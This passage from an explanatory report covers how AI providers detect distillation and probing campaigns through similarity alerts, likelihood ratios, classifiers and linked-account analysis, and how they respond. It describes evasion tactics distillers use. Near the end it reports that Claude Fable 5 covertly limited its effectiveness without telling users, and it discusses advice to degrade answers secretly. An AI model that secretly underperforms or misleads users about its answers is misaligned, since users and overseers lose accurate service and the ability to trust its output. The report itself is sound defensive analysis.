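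That is a short list for staff to check, but it misses 78 of the 100 probers. If the provider requires similarity plus either of the other signals, it catches about 41 probers and flags about 132 ordinary accounts. Staged rules make this tradeoff clear and are easy to explain to a customer who complains. They also save computing time without changing the final list, because the provider can start with the payment records, which are quick to check, and calculate embeddings only for the accounts that remain.

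The drawback is that failing one rule removes an account from consideration, however strong the other evidence is. A first rule that requires a full window of outputs would have excluded almost every user in the reasoning-extraction campaign. The provider therefore needs a separate way to assess accounts with too few outputs, starting with their links to other accounts.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio expresses how much more common a piece of evidence is among probing accounts than among ordinary ones. The similarity alert in the table appears on 90% of probing accounts and 0.3% of ordinary accounts, so its ratio is 300. By Bayes' theorem, the provider multiplies the odds of probing before it saw the evidence E by this ratio:

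$$\frac{P(\text{probing}\mid E)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{probing})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{probing})}{P(E\mid \text{ordinary})}$$

If 1 account in 10,000 is probing, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The similarity alert raises the odds to 0.03, a probability of only 2.9%. A shared card, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raises them to 0.60, or 38%. Synchronised timing, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raises them to 6.0, or 86%.

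Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among probing accounts and among ordinary ones. Cards and timing probably aren't independent in either group. An honest company may pay for six departments' accounts with one card and run all their jobs on the same overnight schedule. A prober who pays for many accounts with one card probably controls them with one program. Once the provider knows that accounts share a card, similar timing adds less evidence than it would alone.

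The provider can deal with this by measuring the signals together. The table uses the same invented rates as before. Its last column gives the probability that an account is probing if it also has a similarity alert, assuming that similarity is independent of the other two signals.

| Shared card | Synchronised | Probing accounts | Ordinary accounts | Joint ratio | Probability with a similarity alert |
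|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 0.6% | 40 | 55% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 1.4% | 11 | 26% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 2.4% | 2.5 | 7% |
| No | No | 54% | 95.6% | 0.56 | 1.7% |

Together, the shared card and synchronised timing have a likelihood ratio of 40, not the 200 obtained by assuming independence, so the probability is 55% instead of 86%. If the provider suspended 100 such accounts, about 45 of them would be innocent, compared with the 14 it would expect if it assumed independence. Synchronised timing has a ratio of 10 over all accounts, but only 2 among accounts that share a card (60% against 30%) and about 4 among those that don't (10% against 2.4%), because the two signals provide much of the same information. The absence of both signals is evidence too, though it only lowers the probability from 2.9% to 1.7% (bottom row).

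The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate of the share of accounts that are probers, which no provider knows precisely. With 1 prober in 1,000 accounts, the same three signals give a probability of 92%, and with 1 in 100,000 they give 11%. A provider can get a rough figure by investigating a random sample of accounts, but if probers are rare, even a sample of several thousand may contain none. The provider can still use the ratios to rank accounts for investigation, because the starting estimate doesn't change their order.

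### A trained classifier

The table of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations, and a provider won't have enough confirmed probers to estimate a ratio for each. A trained classifier gets around this by learning a weight for every signal from past cases. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{probing})}{P(\text{ordinary})} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

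Each x is a signal, such as the similarity score or the number of accounts on the same card, and each w is its learned weight. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, but logistic regression fits all the weights together. If the card and timing signals usually occur together, it gives them less combined weight than it would if they were independent. It can also use the similarity score itself instead of a threshold, so a score just below the threshold still counts.

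Anthropic says it has built several classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting systems for detecting distillation, as well as tools for finding coordinated accounts. OpenAI combines classifiers with protections in the API and investigations of coordinated attempts. It has published one large improvement, a drop from 54.0% to 0.2% in the average success rate of simulated attackers who tried to recover hidden reasoning. These figures aren't detection rates or false-positive rates for accounts.

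Reliable examples for any such classifier are hard to find. The provider can label as probing only the accounts it has already caught, so the classifier learns to recognise campaigns like those and may miss others. Many of these examples are also not independent. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure belong to three campaigns, so a classifier trained on 20,000 of them and tested on the other 4,000 could score well just by recognising the habits of three operators. It would be fairer to train on two of the campaigns and test on the third.

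### Scoring linked accounts as one unit

Once a provider has linked accounts, it can pool all their outputs in one window and measure similarity again. This is the main way to detect campaigns that send only a few requests through each account. For example, 375 accounts with four outputs each fill a window of 1,500. A provider that checks each account separately can compare only 6 pairs of outputs per account, or 2,250 in total. Pooling the outputs gives 1,124,250 pairs, so separate checks would miss 99.8% of them.

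The spread of requests across a group of accounts can suggest coordination that isn't visible in any single account. Suppose 200 accounts send 20,000 requests in a day. If a program assigns the requests to the accounts in turn, each account sends almost exactly 100. If it picks an account at random each time, the counts will vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. Two hundred independent customers would differ far more, with some sending three requests and others a thousand. The variance of the counts divided by their mean is therefore near 0 for assignment in turn, about 1 for random assignment and usually much higher for independent customers. Anthropic suspected this kind of load balancing in the DeepSeek campaign, though it hasn't published a test for it. An operator who knew about the test could easily evade it by assigning requests unevenly.

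The provider should estimate one likelihood ratio for a whole group of linked accounts, by comparing how often groups of probing accounts show the same signals with how often ordinary groups do. Scoring the accounts separately and multiplying the results can greatly overstate the evidence. If each of 300 linked accounts shows slight evidence of probing, with a ratio of 1.1, the product is 1.1³⁰⁰, or more than two trillion, which would make almost any group look certain to be probing. But a single cause, such as a new tax form, may have produced the same slight oddity in all 300 accounts, so the provider may have only one piece of evidence.

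If the provider linked the accounts because they share a card, the ordinary groups in that comparison should be companies of similar size whose staff accounts also share a card. Outputs within such a company are more alike than outputs from random customers, so a threshold based on random groups would flag many of these companies. The provider also can't count the shared card again at its full ratio of 20, because every group in the comparison has one.

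A group can score high even if some of its accounts aren't probing, so the provider still has to check how much each account contributes, for example by calculating what share of its outputs falls into the clusters that made the group suspicious. An account with no outputs in those clusters may have been linked to the group by accident. Stolen API keys can place a legitimate company's account in the group even when the link is real, because the account will contain both the company's own work and the thief's requests.

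### Shared resellers and university networks

Suppose 600 students begin the same programming assignment on the same afternoon. Many opened their accounts that week, they all share the university's few public addresses, and their answers are similar because the question is the same. If a shared network has a ratio of 20, like the shared card in the earlier example, the provider's three ratios are again 300, 20 and 10, and every student would appear to have an 86% chance of being a prober.

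The calculation is wrong because those ratios compare probing accounts with all ordinary accounts, not with these students. Nearly all the students share a network, so among them the ratio for a shared network can't be much above 1. If 60% of them exceed the similarity threshold during the assignment, the ratio for similarity is 90/60 = 1.5. If half are active at the same time, the ratio for timing is 30/50 = 0.6. The product is 0.9, which puts the probability at about 1 in 11,000, slightly lower than before the provider considered these signals.

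The provider can look for accounts that differ from other accounts on the same university network. An account that sends 5,000 requests unrelated to the assignment, and continues through the holidays, stands out more among students than it would in general traffic. Ignoring university networks would be easier, but probers would then use them. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had tightened verification for all of them.

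Resellers cause a similar problem, because all their customers may share a network and a payment method. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that treated all requests from that network as one operator's would have attributed one company's requests to another, and could have blamed unrelated customers as well. Because shared infrastructure only shows who supplied the access, the provider has to identify the users by dividing the group again by content and timing, or by asking the reseller to give each customer a lasting anonymous ID. Aggregators that strip out user data make either approach harder.

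A link between accounts should count for more when the shared feature is rare, as with rare clusters. For example, a network address used by 40 accounts should count for more than one used by 20,000. The provider can also require two links with different causes before it groups accounts together, such as a shared card and a replayed block of reasoning. A shared network address and time zone wouldn't be enough, since everyone in one building has both in common.

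In some cases the reseller itself collects the training data. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to gather its users' exchanges with US models, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought exchanges from outside vendors. The people who wrote those prompts wanted the answers for themselves, so each customer's requests may look ordinary in both text and timing. A provider could still find the reseller's accounts through payment and network records, but a company that only buys the transcripts never sends the provider a request.

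## Telling probing from legitimate repetition, and responding

Most similarity alerts will concern honest customers, because probing is rare. In the previous section's example, the similarity rule flagged 90 of the 100 probing accounts and about 3,000 ordinary ones, so only 3% of its alerts were correct. The table applies the same arithmetic to a million windows, 100 of which contain probing. Its first row uses the 0.3% false-positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured on prompts, and the other rows use lower rates.

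| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A detector that found all 100 cases of probing would raise the share of correct alerts only slightly, from 2.9% to 3.2%. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, one person would need about half a year to check 3,090 alerts.

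False alarms also add up for each customer. If every honest customer had a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each week, each would have a 14% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, the false alarms will fall mostly on customers whose work is repetitive.

### Honest work that looks like probing

A provider can often recognise **a retry loop** from its own logs. When a server is overloaded, software may resend the same request after one second, then two, then four. The prompts are identical and most attempts fail, so the customer collects few outputs. This check doesn't work if the fault is in the customer's software. A program that can't parse the answers may keep resending one prompt and receive 10,000 complete answers, as a distiller sampling repeatedly would, so the provider has to ask the customer what happened.

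**Students assigned the same exercise** produce a cluster that stops growing after the deadline, and their teacher can confirm the assignment. An operator who borrowed the students' accounts could hide in that cluster only by collecting hundreds of answers to one exercise, which would be of little use for training.

**Customer-service templates** produce requests whose timing and content follow the customer's business. A shoe shop's requests rise after a sale, and the inserted content is about shoes and late parcels. Most distillers would have little use for hundreds of requests about late parcels. The subject alone doesn't show that an account is legitimate, though, because NSA, CISA and FBI list customer-service dialogue among the skills that Alibaba copied from US models. If a distiller replayed a real shop's messages at the hours they arrived, neither timing nor content would distinguish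 it from the shop.

**Batch classification**, such as a retailer labeling its reviews, is easy to distinguish from a search for an input that fools the model, because the reviews aren't tiny variations of one text. But someone copying the classifier can also send ordinary reviews and store the labels, and nothing in the prompts or outputs would distinguish that person from the retailer.

To recognize **model evaluations**, a provider can compare the prompts with public benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions. An evaluator mainly needs the test questions, while a distiller has more use for the training questions. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, for example, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained student models on answers to the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, then evaluated them on the test questions. Comparing prompts with public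 benchmarks doesn't help with private tests, or with someone who uses the model's grades to train another model.

**Safety researchers** and attackers both look for requests that get past a model's refusals, so a provider can't tell them apart from the text alone. The provider can register researchers in advance, agree with them on which accounts they will use and which subjects they will test, and check whether their traffic stays within those limits. An independent researcher who hasn't registered will still look like an attacker.

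**Permitted synthetic data** is the hardest case, because only the contract distinguishes it from forbidden distillation. The provider can confirm that the right accounts are collecting the agreed kind and amount of text, but it can't see where the text goes afterwards.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

Windows from one customer resemble each other, so if a provider uses some of them to set the threshold and the rest to test it, the detector will look better than it is. The provider should instead test on customers whose data it didn't use to set the threshold, and on later months. For example, it could set the threshold on data from January to June and test it on September data from other customers.

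Few providers will have enough confirmed cases of probing to measure how well they detect it, but their staff can run probing campaigns against their own API. They should mix these requests with ordinary traffic so that probing makes up several different shares of the total, such as 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%, and report the detection rate for each share. It helps if the people who design the campaigns haven't seen how the detector works.

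The test should also count the requests a prober sends before the first alert. If a detector needed a window of 1,500 requests from each account, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure could have sent almost 36 million requests before it had a full window to examine from any of them.

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove a rate of zero. If a detector passes n independent ordinary windows without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is the p for which that outcome has a 5% chance:

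$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 50 windows, the limit is 5.8%. Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 windows without a false alarm. Sixty windows from each of 50 customers would total 3,000, but they would not be enough if each customer's windows tended to pass or fail together. Similarly, a detector that catches nine of ten test campaigns could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

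An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate among one group of customers. If 2% of customers do batch labelling and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their windows, that adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The provider should report the rate separately for each type of use.

Finally, the provider can run the detector for a month without acting on its alerts. Staff then review the alerts together with a random sample of unflagged windows. Without that sample, they would find the false alarms but not the probing that the detector missed.

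### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that an account is probing, B the benefit of a response if it is, and L the harm if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, or

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If suspending an honest customer does nine times as much harm as suspending a prober does good, the provider should be at least 90% sure that an account is probing before suspending it. If sending a polite question to an honest customer does only a twentieth as much harm as sending one to a prober does good, being 5% sure is enough. These values are judgements, but writing them down makes it harder to treat every alert as grounds for a ban.

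| Evidence | Response | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| One similarity alert | Watch the next windows and look for linked accounts | None |
| Repeated alerts with no obvious innocent cause | Ask what the application does | A few minutes' work |
| No credible answer, or a second sign with a different cause | Limit the request rate and say so | Slower work |
| Several signs that agree | Have a person review the prompts, outputs and account records | The limit stays in place a little longer |
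| The reviewer finds strong evidence of forbidden use | Suspend the account, give the reason and offer an appeal | Loss of service until the appeal succeeds |

A prober can lie when asked what an account is for, but the provider can compare the answer with the traffic. For example, a shoe shop's help desk would have little reason to request 8,000 calculus solutions. Asking also warns the prober, so the provider may want to limit the account first if it is collecting outputs quickly.

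Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025, or about 3%. These figures aren't specific to distillation, and 3% isn't a false-positive rate, because some honest users never appeal, some guilty ones do, and appeal reviewers also make mistakes.

A mistake about a group of linked accounts affects everyone in it. In the online post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme claimed that about 70 colleagues at an agricultural technology company lost access at once and that their administrators had received no warning. Nobody has verified the claim, and the cause is unknown. Even so, warning an organisation's administrator before suspending all of its accounts would have little downside for a provider in most cases.

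### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that its new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning.

One of them is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic has explained the advantage of two stages for a different classifier, which detects harmful content. The first stage uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes anything doubtful to a slower, more accurate second stage. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can tolerate more false alarms. For example, if it passes on 5% of honest requests and the second stage blocks 1% of those, the system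 blocks one honest request in 2,000.

Anthropic says the extraction classifier has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% and is about as robust as its bioweapons safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That rate doesn't belong in the table at the start of this section, which counts windows scored for similarity, because the classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning. It wouldn't detect a distiller who collects ordinary answers, however similar those answers are. If the rate applies to single requests, a customer who sends 10,000 honest requests a day could lose up to ten of them to false positives.

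With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also lets only the organisation that made a request use the reasoning it produced, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. If a request contains reasoning from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without returning an error, according to Anthropic's support page. The next response may be slower and use more tokens. Anthropic automatically links accounts under one parent organisation, so most honest companies should not have this problem.

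Providers can cap the usage of persistent abusers or ban them. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude produced no answer. Charging makes trial and error expensive for probers, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate users also pay when the filter makes a mistake. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic charges only where it estimates the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. Refunding users who appeal successfully would remove most of the unfairness.

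The estimated reduction of 90 to 99% comes from Anthropic's own measurements, without an independent audit. It covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform, so a distiller who moved to another company's model would still count towards the reduction. According to Clubic, Anthropic also says it doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

### Giving suspects altered answers

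The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to alter answers in ways that suspected distillers aren't supposed to notice, so that they benefit less from copying. The advice includes varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning and making the style inconsistent, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Providers can also move suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them.

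It is less clear how much evidence this requires. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts. Help Net Security reports that providers can alter answers without notice in "confirmed" cases, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as covering "high-confidence" malicious requests. The difference matters because if a provider altered answers after a single similarity alert, about 97 of every 100 affected windows would belong to honest customers.

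The argument for secrecy is that an operator who is blocked knows to go elsewhere. The agencies say the accused companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A slightly worse answer does not alert their software, and the operator may spend money training on poor data.

But an honest customer doesn't get a signal either. A pharmacist who receives a shallower answer about drug interactions may rely on it, and she won't appeal a decision she doesn't know about. The provider also loses the complaints that would have revealed its false positives. According to the advisory, distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so the intended targets may be more likely to notice than anyone else. An alteration that reaches the same correct answer by a different route does an honest customer little harm, but a weaker model can get the answer wrong.

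Anthropic had already tried hidden safeguards for a related purpose. According to its documentation, Claude Fable 5 would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, the company made the safeguard visible, as the software developer Willison (2026) describes on his blog. Flagged requests now fall back openly to an older model, and API customers receive a reason. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them sooner with few false positives. It nevertheless called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported.

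### A defence that treats every account the same

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS) offers a way to make copying less useful without deciding who is a suspect. The randomness in a language model's choice of words comes from numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. LADS changes how the provider picks the seed:

1. It puts each prompt in a bucket with prompts of similar meaning.
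2. It counts how many prompts the account has sent in that bucket so far.
3. It calculates the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret function.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers are as varied and as good as before. But its first prompt in a bucket has the same seed as every other account's first prompt in that bucket. If a distiller asks one question through 50 accounts, it gets the same answer 50 times. If the prompts differ slightly, the answers will be similar but not identical.

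Diao and colleagues tested this on students trained to solve mathematics problems and write code. Before training, a Llama model solved 43.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on ordinary answers raised this to 73.4%, and training on LADS answers to 62.7%. Across five combinations of student and test, the students kept between 56% and 81% of the usual improvement, so LADS slows distillation but doesn't prevent it.

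The experiment probably favored the method, because the simulated distiller asked each question in ten different wordings. A distiller with ten times as many different questions would share fewer seeds. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens when prompts cover many subjects, and that a distiller who worked out the buckets could send all similar prompts through one account. But that would make the account's own window more repetitive and easier for a similarity detector to flag.

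LADS doesn't produce false accusations, but it does disadvantage honest users with many accounts. Diao and colleagues give the example of large academic evaluations, which would receive less varied answers, and recommend a separate access route for them. LADS would also make unrelated users' answers to similar prompts more alike, so a provider that adopted it would need a new baseline for similarity between accounts.

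### What the provider keeps

A provider that compares requests over several weeks has to keep some information about each one. Anthropic used to offer zero data retention, discarding prompts and answers after analysing them. It replaced this with 30 days of storage for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Its reason was that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange alone would miss it.

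Thirty days is still short for slow probing. An account that sends six requests a day would leave only 180 in storage, far fewer than the 1,500 needed to fill a window. Keeping text longer would help, but it would also expose more of every customer's private business if someone stole the records.

Storing embeddings instead of text only partly reduces the risk. Someone who steals an embedding and has the same encoder can test guesses about the text. If the embedding of "The patient has tested positive for HIV" matches the stolen one almost exactly, the thief has learned roughly what the text said. The thief can also train a model to turn embeddings back into text, which works best for short passages. Embeddings therefore need the same access controls and deletion dates as the text.

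Some records reveal less. Guesses are harder to test against SimHash's short bit strings if the provider keeps the random directions secret. A running sum of an account's embeddings is enough to calculate mean similarity, and any one output is hard to recover from a sum of 1,500. But the sum still shows roughly what the account is about, and after one output it is just that output's embedding.

If the provider may not store a customer's text, it can calculate an embedding while it answers each request, add it to the running sum, and discard the text and the embedding. The provider then can't use measures that need individual outputs, such as nearest-neighbour similarity, or recalculate old scores when it changes its encoder. A reviewer also has nothing to read, and the customer has nothing to cite in an appeal. Some contracts may forbid keeping even the sum.

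Help Net Security describes an arrangement in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud. Automated systems send their alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This would suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its API key, but if the customer itself is copying the model, the alerts go to the prober.
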